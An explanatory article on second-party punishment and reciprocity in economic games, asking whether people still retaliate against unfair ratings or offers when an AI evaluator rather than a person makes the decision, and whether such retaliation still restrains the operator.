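# Do people still punish unfair treatment when an AI system makes the decision?

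## What are second-party punishment and reciprocity?

Second-party punishment occurs when the victim of a wrong gives something up to penalize the wrongdoer. Economists and psychologists study it mostly with small games for real money, in which a player can give up part of their own earnings to reduce those of someone who has treated them badly. It is part of a wider pattern called reciprocity, in which people answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, even when they don't benefit from doing so. The prospect of such reactions may deter people with power over others from mistreating them where no law or contract does. AI systems now make some of the decisions that used to provoke these reactions.

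A hypothetical worker, Mira, answers calls for an insurance company. Her manager rates her month's work two out of five, which costs her a $200 bonus. A fair review of her calls would have given her a four. On Friday, the manager asks her to work a Saturday shift that pays $120. Mira had planned to take it and could use the money, but she refuses. She gives up $120, and the manager has to answer calls himself or explain an understaffed shift to his own boss.

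Now suppose the two comes from software that analyses Mira's recorded calls, and nobody at the company looks at the score before it reaches payroll. She still loses $200, and refusing the Saturday shift still costs her $120. But the software would not lose a weekend if she refused. The company may lose a little if calls go unanswered, and the shift supervisor, who had no part in the rating, may lose more. Mira may refuse anyway, or she may let it go because there is nobody to be angry at or because she takes the score as a plain fact about her calls.

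### The terms

Mira's refusal in the first telling is second-party punishment. If a colleague with a good rating had turned down the shift in protest, that would have been third-party punishment, a sanction from an observer whom the wrong did not harm. Both kinds of punisher spend their own resources to make the wrongdoer worse off, as Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026) point out in *Severity over source*. In experiments, the resource is money. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Social norms and human cooperation*, describe a third-party design in which an observer can spend one unit of her own money to take three from a player who behaved badly. Outside the laboratory, they note, punishing someone can bring retaliation, a damaged relationship, lost time and emotional tension.

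Some definitions don't require the punisher to give anything up. *Human and nonhuman norms* counts any negative response from the individual who suffered the violation as second-party punishment, including withdrawing or signaling displeasure with a scowl. The narrower definition, which requires a sacrifice, is more useful for thinking about Mira, because someone who gives up $120 to make a point is clearly not just doing what suits her.

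Punishment is an act that can stem from reciprocity, which is a disposition to answer kind treatment with kindness (positive reciprocity) or unkind treatment with unkindness (negative reciprocity), even when there is nothing to gain. Malmendier et al. (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, note that labour economists see both kinds in the workplace, where firms pay above the market wage in the hope that workers will reciprocate, and workers who feel mistreated retaliate against their employer.

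*Fairness and Retaliation* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) distinguishes reciprocity from altruism, which is kindness that doesn't depend on the other side being kind, and from retaliating for future gain. The standard example of retaliating for future gain is tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move (Milinski, 2026, *Economic Games*). A player may follow it out of self-interest, punishing now so that the partner cooperates later. Someone who acts from reciprocity would also retaliate in the final round, when there is no future gain to be had.

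Exploitation means using power over someone to give them less than a fair return. The most general definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is broader: A exploits B when A takes unfair advantage of B. Philosophers still dispute whether the unfairness lies in what B ends up with, how the deal came about, or both. Mira could complain on either ground, because her rating is too low and, in the second version of her story, nobody checked it.

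An informal check is a restraint on the powerful that comes from how people react, not from a law, contract or audit. If the manager had given Mira her four because he wanted to avoid a month of empty Saturdays, the check would have worked without any punishment. An AI evaluator is an AI system whose output wholly or largely determines how a person is rated, paid, selected or served. The insurance company is its operator, the party that deploys the evaluator and gains or loses from its decisions. In the first version of the story, one man both made the decision and felt the refusal, but in the second, those roles are separate.

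### Leaving, giving up and appealing

Suppose the company finds that Mira does less work in the month after the rating. That alone does not show that she retaliated. We also need to know whether she would have worked less if she had felt no grievance, or if doing so had hurt nobody.

A worker who quits after an unfair rating may simply have found a better-paid job, which she would have gained from taking after a fair rating too. Game theorists can model leaving as a separate choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, describe a version with a third option, withdrawal, which pays both players the same fixed amount. A player who withdraws no longer depends on the other and need not wish them any harm. Quitting can still be punishment when someone gives up a job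 she would rather keep so that her boss has to manage without her. Even then, it may not work. Fehr and Gächter argue that a worker who turns down a stingy wage has no leverage over the firm if she knows somebody else will accept it.

Discouragement is harder to tell from retaliation. If careful and careless calls both score a two, a worker whose pay depends on the score gains nothing by taking care and would ease off even without resentment. The useful evidence comes from settings where pay never depended on the score. If effort still drops there after an unfair rating, a lost incentive cannot be the reason. But the rating may have convinced a worker like Mira that she is bad at her job, which is neither a lost incentive nor retaliation.

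The contrast is sharper in the "fair wage-effort hypothesis" of the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, which Gächter and Thöni describe. Under this hypothesis, workers compare their wage with the wage they consider fair. Effort rises with the wage up to that fair level, and raises beyond it have no further effect. Workers paid less than they consider fair therefore hold back effort, even though doing so does not raise their pay.

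Mira might also appeal to get her $200, filing a form that asks for a person to listen to the calls again. An appeal is a formal check because it follows an existing procedure and can succeed without the manager losing anything. But an appeal can also be retaliation, as when a worker files a hopeless one only to make her manager take an afternoon to answer it.

### Five games

Real workplaces mix all of these motives, and most people expect to deal with their boss again. Experimenters therefore have strangers play anonymously, often only once, so that retaliating cannot bring a later reward. Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) object in *Know your neighbor* that most daily dealings are between people who know each other, and that results from a game without any social context may not apply to them. Below, a "selfish" player means one who cares only about their own money and expects others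 to do the same.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer receives $10 and offers some of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A selfish responder takes any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers a single dollar. (Offering nothing is also a possible solution, because the responder loses nothing by accepting.) Rejecting an offer of $2 is second-party punishment, which costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. Experimenters often have responders state their smallest acceptable offer in advance, which shows how they would respond to every possible offer, not only the one they receive.

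The experimenter can also change how much a rejection reduces the payoffs. Thielmann and colleagues describe a version that multiplies both shares after a rejection by a number δ between 0 and 1. If the proposer offers *g* out of $10, a rejection leaves the proposer with (10 − *g*) × δ and the responder with *g* × δ. With δ at 0, this is the ordinary game. With δ at 0.5, rejecting $2 leaves the proposer with $4 and the responder with $1. With δ at 1, a rejection changes nothing. In an impunity game, a rejection wipes out only the responder's share, so a responder who turns down $2 loses it while the proposer keeps $8. Mira's refused Saturday would be much like this if it affected nobody behind the software.

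In the *dictator game*, one player divides $10 and the other must accept the division. A selfish dictator keeps everything. The recipient can neither punish nor reciprocate, so fear of rejection can't explain why a dictator gives money. This helps researchers interpret the ultimatum game, where a player could make a generous offer out of decency or to avoid rejection.

The dictator game also helps show why responders reject unequal offers. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, by Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, stresses that a rejection need not come from any attachment to fairness. A spiteful player who hates to end up behind would also rather see both get nothing than accept $2 against $8. The study therefore has the same people play dictator too. A player who rejects unequal offers and splits the money evenly as dictator looks like a defender of fairness, while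 one who rejects them and gives nothing as dictator does not. Either kind of rejection costs the proposer $8, so spite could restrain a greedy proposer as effectively as principle does.

The *trust game* mainly measures positive reciprocity. A trustor and a trustee each start with $10. The trustor may send some of hers to the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends $4, the trustee receives $12 and may return any part of it. If he returns $6, she finishes with $12 and he with $16, so both gain. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and a selfish trustor who expects this sends nothing. Returning money is positive reciprocity. Keeping it all after a small transfer might be negative reciprocity, but a selfish trustee would do the same. The trustor also has no way to punish a trustee who returns nothing. Thielmann and colleagues describe an extended version, the moonlighting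 game, in which the trustor can also take money and the trustee can pay to reduce the trustor's earnings, which makes retaliation observable.

The *gift-exchange game* is the closest to Mira's job. An employer offers a wage and names a desired level of effort. A worker who accepts gets that wage however much effort she then chooses to make. In the version Fehr and Gächter describe, effort *e* runs from 1 to 10, the employer earns 10*e* − *w*, and the worker earns *w* − *c*(*e*), where *w* is the wage and *c*(*e*) is what the effort costs her. The lowest effort costs nothing. Suppose the wage is 30 cents and an effort of 5 costs the worker 6 cents. She earns 24 cents and the employer earns 20 if she chooses 5, but if she chooses 1, she earns 30 and the employer loses 20. A selfish worker always chooses 1, so a selfish employer pays as little as possible.

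Workers show positive reciprocity when they work hard in return for a good wage. Negative reciprocity is usually measured by low effort in return for a poor wage, which Fehr and Gächter call punishing the firm. Strictly, this isn't second-party punishment, because slacking saves the worker money. It still counts as reciprocity if effort changes with the wage, since a selfish worker's effort would stay at 1 whatever the wage. In an actual job, slacking can be costly because it risks a bonus or the job itself.

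In the *public goods game with punishment*, again following Fehr and Gächter, four players start with 20 tokens each. Each player keeps some tokens and puts the rest into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a contributor gets back less than she puts in, but the group gets 1.6 tokens in total. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone keeps everything, and with 32 if everyone contributes everything. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the free rider with 44.

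The players then see what everyone contributed, and each can reduce another's earnings by three tokens for every token they spend. A contributor who spends 3 tokens drops to 21 and brings the free rider down to 35. Selfish players never spend anything on this, and since they expect no punishment, they contribute nothing either. Paying to cut the free rider's earnings is second-party punishment because the free riding hurt the punisher. Without the punishment stage, an angry contributor can only stop contributing, which also hurts the other contributors and looks the same as selfishness to an onlooker.

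### Two questions about AI evaluators

When the unfair rating, wage or offer comes from an AI evaluator, do people still react? And does the reaction still restrain anyone?

Whether people still punish unfair treatment by an AI system is a separate question from whether their punishment gives anyone a reason to change the system. People might stop reacting because the score looks objective or because software seems the wrong sort of thing to resent. An operator could then push ratings down without resistance, a danger that *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) calls "silent exploitation". Or people might stay as angry as ever and retaliate just as hard, but the loss might fall on a shift supervisor, on customers or on nobody, so whoever could change the software would have no reason to. Even a weak reaction could affect an operator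 that uses one evaluator for ten thousand workers, if a few hundred of them turned down the same Saturday shift.

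## How does the threat of retaliation restrain people with power over others?

A manager who expects trouble over an unfair rating has a reason to give a fair one. Refusing the Saturday shift comes too late to help Mira, who has already lost her bonus. If the threat of retaliation restrains people with power, they should behave better whenever the other side can retaliate, even before anyone does. Evidence that people punish unfair treatment isn't enough to show this.

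### Offers with and without a veto

The simplest test is to take away the responder's veto, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game. Proposers who offered money only out of fairness would offer the same amount in both games. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) had people play both games for real money and found significantly different outcomes, even after doubling the sum. They concluded that fairness alone can't explain proposers' behavior.

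Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show roughly how large the difference is. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a 2011 meta-analysis of the dictator game by Christoph Engel, in which 64 percent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3 percent of the money.

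Those figures come from separate collections of experiments. *Social preferences across different populations* gives a better comparison because it applies similar selection rules to both games, such as leaving out experiments with hypothetical money. Offers averaged 41.5 percent in 96 ultimatum results and 25.3 percent in 144 dictator results. With $10 to divide, proposers therefore offer about $1.60 more when the other player can refuse. Correcting for publication bias narrows the gap from about 16 percentage points to 12.

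The gap also varies between countries. The same meta-analysis estimates that in the least developed countries, dictators already offer about 36 percent, and proposers, who face the threat of rejection, offer only slightly more, about 42 percent, a difference that could be chance. In the most developed countries, dictators offer 21 percent, and the threat of rejection nearly doubles the offer to 38 percent.

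The threat of rejection is stronger than the 16 percent rejection rate implies, because proposers mostly avoid offers that would provoke a refusal. Most responders turn down offers of 20 percent or less.

### When unfairness stops paying

A proposer who cares only about money might still offer a decent share if she expects responders to reject low offers. Suppose she has $10 to divide and expects responders to accept $4 with probability 0.95, $3 with probability 0.7, $2 with probability 0.45 and $1 with probability 0.25. Her expected earnings are the amount she would keep multiplied by the probability that the offer is accepted. Offering $4 earns her 6 × 0.95 = $5.70 on average, while offering $1 earns her 9 × 0.25 = $2.25.

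| Offer | She keeps | First group accepts | Expected earnings | Second group accepts | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 0.95 | **$5.70** | 0.98 | $5.88 |
| $3 | $7 | 0.70 | $4.90 | 0.93 | $6.51 |
| $2 | $8 | 0.45 | $3.60 | 0.90 | $7.20 |
| $1 | $9 | 0.25 | $2.25 | 0.85 | **$7.65** |

The best of these offers for the proposer falls from $4 to $1, although the proposer is no greedier than before. In the second group, 15 percent still refuse $1, but that is too few to make a low offer a bad choice.

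In general, treating someone unfairly stops paying when

*p* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *L* is the loss that punishment causes the decider, and *g* is what the decider gains from being unfair. Take an even split as the fair option and assume that everyone accepts it. Offering $1 instead of $5 gains the proposer $4. With the first group, she has a 0.75 chance of losing the $9 she kept for herself, which is an expected loss of $6.75, so the low offer doesn't pay. With the second group, the expected loss is only $1.35, and it does. The condition also explains why she stops short of an even split with the first group. Offering $4 gains her $1 and exposes her to an expected loss of just $0.30.

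The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose the first group rejects as often as before, but a rejection destroys only half of each player's money. The expected loss from offering $1 drops to about $3.38. That is less than the $4 gain, so the proposer expects to earn more by offering $1 than by splitting evenly, even though three in four responders reject the offer. Furious people may therefore restrain nobody, for example when they punish software and its operator loses nothing.

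Groups somewhat like the second one appear when the stakes are high. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes an experiment that Andersen and others published in 2011. In villages in Northeast India, 916 people played the ultimatum game for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, responders rejected low offers less often and proposers offered a smaller share, as the condition predicts. The pooled results of Oosterbeek and colleagues show a much smaller effect in the same direction, with the share offered falling by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest sums, relative to national income per head. Offers fell far more in the invented example, so real proposers are probably not just maximizing their expected earnings.

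The probabilities in the example are the proposer's own expectations, and she may be wrong. The threat does not restrain a proposer who underestimates how likely people are to retaliate, while one who overestimates this makes generous offers to people who would have accepted less.

The threat of rejection does not restrain some AI systems. Polachek and colleagues also had ten language models divide money in both games, and only five offered a larger share when the other player could refuse. The others, including GPT-4o, gave more as dictators than as proposers. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish proposer of economic theory. It gave almost nothing as dictator, and in its written reasoning as proposer it worked through how little it could offer without risking a rejection. Newer models have since surpassed all ten, but retaliation can influence an AI evaluator's decisions only if the system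 or its operator takes it into account.

### Switching the threat on and off

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested the threat more directly by having the same people play with and without the power to punish. Their 112 students played the public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first while others played them second. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round. The price per point rose with the number a player assigned to the same person, so one point cost 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

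The economists tried to remove every selfish reason to punish. In some sessions they reshuffled the groups each round. In the others they kept the groups together but listed the contributions in random order, so nobody could track another person's behaviour across rounds.

Cooperation held up when players could punish each other and collapsed when they could not. Players in the reshuffled groups contributed 11.5 tokens on average with punishment and 3.7 without it. In the fixed groups, the gap had widened by the last round, to 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without it, and 82.5 percent of players who could punish contributed all their tokens. Cooperation usually collapses without punishment, as in 12 earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, where 73 percent of 1,042 players contributed nothing in the final round.

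The timing is the best evidence that players were reacting to the threat itself. Contributions jumped in the first round after players gained the power to punish, when they chose how much to contribute before anyone had lost a token. In the sessions that ran in the opposite order, contributions fell as soon as players lost that power, which suggests that the jump wasn't just the effect of a fresh start.

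The punishment was also heavy enough to satisfy the condition. A player who free rides on three full contributors gains 12 tokens, ending with 44 instead of 32. In the fixed groups, players who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, each of which removed 10 percent of their earnings. At that rate, the free rider would lose about 30 of his 44 tokens. The cost to each punisher was low because three people could share it. If each assigned him two points, together they would remove 60 percent of his earnings at a cost of 2 tokens each.

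In 2002, the same two economists ran a stricter version in which no two players met twice. Contributions again rose when players could punish and fell when they could not. If an offender behaved better later, therefore, only other players could benefit, not the one who had punished.

### Victims and onlookers

Everyone who punished a free rider in these groups was also one of his victims. Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether outsiders punish too. In their third-party game, a dictator divides 100 points between himself and another player, and an observer can spend some of her own 50 points to punish him. More than half of the observers did so when the dictator gave away less than half. Victims who had the same option punished much more heavily.

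*Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) suggests that even this may overstate how much outsiders care. The only action observers can take in the usual game is to punish, and the other players see the result. Observers also have to say in advance how they would respond to a series of divisions that vary in fairness, which may make them think the experimenter expects a reaction.

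Pedersen and his colleagues therefore built a game without these features. Each of 315 students started with $5. A computer script posing as a human player took either $4 or nothing from the student or from a stranger. In the next round, with no other player watching, the student could give that player money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar they removed from the player. After a $4 theft, 21 of 61 victims punished, compared with 11 of 65 witnesses. Thirteen victims removed at least $4, but only two witnesses did.

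The $4 mark matters because, as Pedersen and colleagues argue, punishment has to cancel the unfair gain to deter anyone. It also has to be likely enough. Even if all 21 punishing victims had removed the full $5, the average loss across the 61 would have been about $1.72. A player who cared only about money and knew these odds would still have taken $4. Victims in this game acted alone, whereas a free rider in the public goods game faced three victims at once.

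If onlookers seldom pay to punish, an unfair decision-maker mainly has to worry about the people he has wronged. It therefore matters whether those people react when the decision-maker is a machine.

### Punishing the wrong people

The threat of retaliation restrains people only to the extent that they expect more punishment for being unfair than for being fair. In some places the difference is small. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished high contributors as much as low ones, a pattern known as antisocial punishment. In several places, this cancelled the benefit of having punishment at all.

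Elsewhere, players mostly punished low contributors, so the original result holds for those societies. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Informal punishment therefore seems to work worst where the law is also weak, so it may not be able to replace the law there.

Spite may be part of the reason retaliation sometimes fails to restrain people. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that among people who rejected unequal offers in an ultimatum game, 70 to 72 percent split the money evenly in a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, but 15 to 17 percent gave nothing. Spite can restrain a greedy proposer in a two-person bargain, but in a group, a spiteful player may punish anyone who is doing well. Brañas-Garza and colleagues add that when punishers break the norm themselves, offenders may see the punishment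 as mere coercion, and the conflict can escalate.

Nikos Nikiforakis studied this kind of escalation in another 2008 experiment. He added a stage to the public goods game in which players could punish those who had punished them, and they did so about a quarter of the time. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

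Revenge was much harder in Fehr and Gächter's experiment because players learned how much they had been punished but never by whom. Anonymity can therefore preserve the threat of punishment by protecting those who punish. Mira doesn't have that protection, because her manager knows she turned down the Saturday shift and will rate her again next month.

### Threats that nobody carries out

The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a broader objection in 2012. He accepted that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but he doubted that individuals punishing at their own expense sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, people tend to gossip about offenders, mock them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice, or they act together so that nobody bears the burden alone.

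One of Fehr and Gächter's own real examples fits Guala's description rather well. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strike-breakers, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. This surely hurt the strike-breakers, but no single neighbour gave up much to do it.

Gächter replied to Guala that effective punishment should be rare, because people seldom need to carry out a threat that others believe. His experiments with Fehr partly support this. In five of the ten fixed groups, all four players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, which left no free riders to punish.

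The reply is good, but it makes the threat hard to study in the field. A workplace where nobody ever retaliates looks much the same whether the managers fear retaliation or the workers have given up. To tell the two apart, we would have to see whether managers' decisions get worse once the threat is gone.

Guala's point about sanctions that require little sacrifice from the punisher also weakens the informal check less than it weakens theories about why people punish. The deterrence condition doesn't include the punisher's sacrifice, which matters only because it affects how likely people are to punish. A boycott that requires almost no sacrifice from each neighbour can deter a strike-breaker as well as a sanction that requires a large one, provided it hurts him enough.

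### People who cannot afford to refuse

The cost of refusing an unfair offer affects poor people most. In the Indian villages, a responder who turned down a fifth of the 20,000 rupees would have given up about 320 hours' wages. Mira can refuse a $120 shift if her rent is paid. A colleague who is behind on his rent probably can't, and a manager who knows this can give him the two with less fear of retaliation.

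People who are unlikely to retaliate often couldn't do much damage if they did. A worker who is easy to replace, for example, causes the firm almost no loss by walking out, however angry he is. The threat of retaliation therefore gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to exploit.

Such workers can make up for some of this by acting together, as the three contributors did when they paid 2 tokens each to take 26 from a free rider. Those players could see what everyone had contributed, but a worker who sees only his own rating may not know that anyone else has a reason to join him.

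## Does retaliation depend on what the other party intended?

Mira loses $200 whether her manager or software gives her a rating of two. The source of the rating shouldn't matter much if people retaliate because they lost out, but it should matter a great deal if they retaliate because someone chose to treat them badly, since software that scores phone calls has no intent to harm her. Economists argued about this long before companies used AI evaluators, and tested it by using dice or a simple computer program to determine the offer.

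### Disliking unequal results

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal results, especially when they are the ones who end up behind. With two players, the satisfaction *U* that a player gets from a result is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where *x* is the player's own money and *y* is the other player's. The envy parameter α measures how much it bothers her to be behind, and β how much it bothers her to be ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α. For a selfish player, both are zero.

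The formula gives a rule for when to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. Let *s* be the share that the proposer offers, and suppose it is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so a responder who accepts ends up behind by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to her. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth zero. She therefore rejects if *s* is less than α(1 − 2*s*), or, after rearranging, if

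*s* < α / (1 + 2α)

When α, the weight a responder puts on getting less than the other player, is 1, she rejects any offer below one third of the total. An offer of $3 out of $10 leaves her $4 behind and is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, so she rejects it. An offer of $4 leaves her $2 behind and is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she accepts it. When α is 1/3, the threshold is 20 percent, and it stays below half however large α is.

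This calculation does not include the proposer's reasons, but its result depends heavily on who gets the rest of the money. Suppose a computer program offers $2 out of $10 to a responder whose α is 1. If nobody receives the other $8, nobody ends up with more than she does, so she accepts this offer and any other above zero. If the $8 goes to a human beneficiary, a person who collects what the program earns, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4, so she rejects the offer, just as she would if that person had made it.

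Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt treat this as an empirical question whose answer depends on the social setting and on how visible and close the other people are. Mira's $200 stays with the insurance company, and she may or may not see its owners as $200 ahead at her expense.

The theory also implies that even very envious people will stop refusing offers once a refusal can't make the result more equal. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1997 experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer faced several responders. A random draw decided which of those who accepted would get the money, so no responder could block a bad offer alone. By the fifth round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15 percent.

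### Answering unkindness

The rival theories start from what people think of each other's motives. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), Rabin assumes that people like to help those who are helping them and hurt those who are hurting them. He measures kindness by comparing what a player gives with what she could have given. A proposer who could give anything from $0 to $10 is neutral if she gives $5, the midpoint. If she gives $2, she is $3 below the midpoint, and dividing that by the $10 range gives a kindness of −0.3. A responder who cares about kindness then gets some satisfaction from making her worse off.

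A proposer with only one possible offer cannot vary what the responder receives, so Rabin sets her kindness to zero. The same applies when dice determine the offer. A responder who cares only about money and intentions should therefore accept any positive sum that dice award her, even when another person keeps the rest. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger reached the same prediction in 2004, when they extended Rabin's approach to games in which players take turns.

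Models that include intentions are awkward to use, because a responder's view of an offer depends on how she thinks the proposer expected her to respond. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter, but left them out to keep their model simple.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combined the two approaches. They first asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of different divisions of 10 Swiss francs, from −100 to +100. Keeping 8 francs and giving the student 2 scored −71.9 when the other person could choose any division, −31.5 when no other division was possible, and −9.1 when every alternative would have been worse for the student. The students evidently cared about both the choice and the money, since they rated the same division as less unkind when the other person had no alternative, but still somewhat unkind.

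Falk and Fischbacher therefore multiply two numbers to get perceived kindness. One is the difference between the two players' payoffs. The other is an intention factor, which is 1 when the player meant to be unkind and had a better option, and smaller otherwise. Simplified, a responder in their model rejects an offer if

ρ × ϑ × *D* × *L* > the offer

where ρ is how strongly she reciprocates, ϑ is the intention factor, *D* is how far behind she would be if she accepted, and *L* is what the rejection takes from the other player.

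With ρ = 0.1, a responder rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 if a person chose it, because the left side is 0.1 × 1 × 6 × 8 = 4.8, which is more than 2. If dice chose the offer and ϑ drops to 0.3, the left side is 1.44 and she accepts. She would still reject $1 from the dice, because 0.1 × 0.3 × 8 × 9 = 2.16, which is more than 1. If nobody receives the machine's share, *L* is zero and she accepts any offer.

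| Who makes a low offer, and who keeps the rest | Only results matter | Only intentions matter | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chooses and keeps the rest | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Dice or a machine choose, and a person keeps the rest | Reject just as often | Accept | Reject less often |
| A machine chooses, and nobody keeps the rest | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A person chooses and keeps the rest even after a rejection | Accept | Accept | Accept |

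The theories' predictions differ only in the second row, which assumes that the responder holds nobody responsible for the machine. In Falk and Fischbacher's account, an action reveals an intention if the person had a fair alternative and controlled the choice. Mira's software may not meet either condition, but the company that bought it meets both. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) point out in *Testing theories of fairness* that politicians and business leaders often claim there is no alternative, which makes it harder to accuse them of bad intentions. A manager could make a similar excuse by blaming the software.

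### Offers from dice and computers

In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) pioneered the comparison between offers chosen by a person and offers drawn at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when they were drawn at random, although some still refused them. Falk and colleagues criticize the design because only participants who faced human proposers had to decide beforehand what they themselves would offer, and because Blount told responders in one condition about proposers who didn't exist.

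Gary Charness ran a similar test in 2004 with the gift-exchange game, where either an employer or chance set the wage. He found little sign that workers rewarded a good wage more when an employer had chosen it. Falk and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Extra effort increased the total amount of money, so workers may have worked harder for that reason alone. They also played ten rounds with different partners, and employers could be more or less generous but couldn't hurt anyone.

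Falk and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. In it, 112 students played the moonlighting game once, each starting with 12 points. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second player or give up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second player could then give points back, or spend points to remove three times as many from the first player. In one condition, the first player chose the move. In the other, an experimenter determined it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of each second player. The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier experiment, so second players had no reason to expect worse outcomes from the dice than from a person.

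If second players cared only about results, they would retaliate equally whether the first player or the dice made the choice. A first player who takes 6 points has 18, and the second player has 6. Each point the second player then spends narrows the gap by two, so spending is worthwhile for anyone whose α is above 0.5.

Second players removed an average of 8.09 points when the first player chose to take 6 points, and 1.43 when a dice roll determined the same outcome. When the taking was deliberate, at least a quarter of them left the first player with nothing. Intentions also affected rewards. Second players rewarded a gift of 6 points with an average of 6.55 points if the first player chose to give it, and 1.39 if the dice determined it. Every second player responded to at least some of the human choices, but 30 percent did not respond to any outcome determined by dice. Another 39 percent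 rewarded or punished outcomes determined by dice, which fits the combined theory better than either of the others.

One referee questioned the size of the difference. Second players had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible move, but a bad roll may make people angry only once it has cost them money. If so, the experiment exaggerates the importance of intentions.

Falk and colleagues also describe an experiment from 2003 that involved no machine. Proposers had to choose between an 8:2 split and one alternative. Responders rejected the 8:2 split 44 percent of the time when the alternative was 5:5, but 9 percent of the time when it was 10:0. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts the same rate in both cases.

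Intentions seem to matter less outside universities. In *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2007) ran the ultimatum game for €10 with a representative sample of Dutch adults. In one version a person chose the offer, and in the other a computer picked one of eight possible divisions at random, with a second participant still receiving the other share. When a person had chosen an offer of €3, 31.7 percent of responders accepted it, compared with 49.0 percent when the computer had picked it. About half of the responders therefore rejected €3 even though nobody had decided to offer them so little. The economists estimate an average α (the aversion to receiving less than the other person) of about 1.9, which by itself puts the rejection threshold just below 40 percent of the total. Intentions mattered more to young and highly educated people, the usual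 participants in laboratory experiments.

Even the 17-point gap may not be entirely due to intentions. The computer was as likely to offer nothing as to offer an almost equal share, while most people offered close to half. Bellemare and colleagues also found that responders were harsher on low offers they thought unlikely. A low offer from the computer was less surprising, which could explain some of the leniency toward it.

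Children seem to pay even less attention to the source of an offer. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* reports that school-aged children rejected an 8:2 split in 13 of 17 cases when a coin flip had produced it and in 4 of 5 when another child had chosen it directly. The second sample is very small, but nearly all the children had called the coin flip a fair way to decide, and most of them still rejected its result.

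### Why the computer experiments disagree

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people while they responded to offers that supposedly came from other people or from a computer. The participants rejected offers of $1 and $2 out of $10 more often when they thought a person had made them. Fehr and Schmidt's theory, in which people dislike unequal payoffs whatever anyone intended, predicts the same result, because nobody received the computer's share. The study therefore doesn't prove that intentions matter, although it is sometimes taken as proof.

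Ten years later, Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, found that responders accepted offers from a computer and from people at almost the same rate (53 and 52 percent). Each offer divided €12, €15 or €18 between the proposer, the responder and a third player, who sat opposite the responder and had no say. If the responder rejected an offer, all three got nothing.

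The result is partly due to the third player. Suppose the computer keeps €8 out of €15, gives the third player €5 and gives the responder €2. A responder who ignores the computer's €8 is still €3 behind the third player, who is a person. If her α is 1, each euro she is behind cancels out a euro she receives, so the offer is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her and she rejects it. The median responder accepted 29 percent of such offers from the computer and 33 percent of those from people.

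But responders also rejected offers that were low for both people, such as €2 each with €11 for the computer. The median responder accepted 2 percent of these offers. Every theory in the table predicts that she will accept them, because she gets as much as the only other person who receives money, and the computer has no intentions for her to punish.

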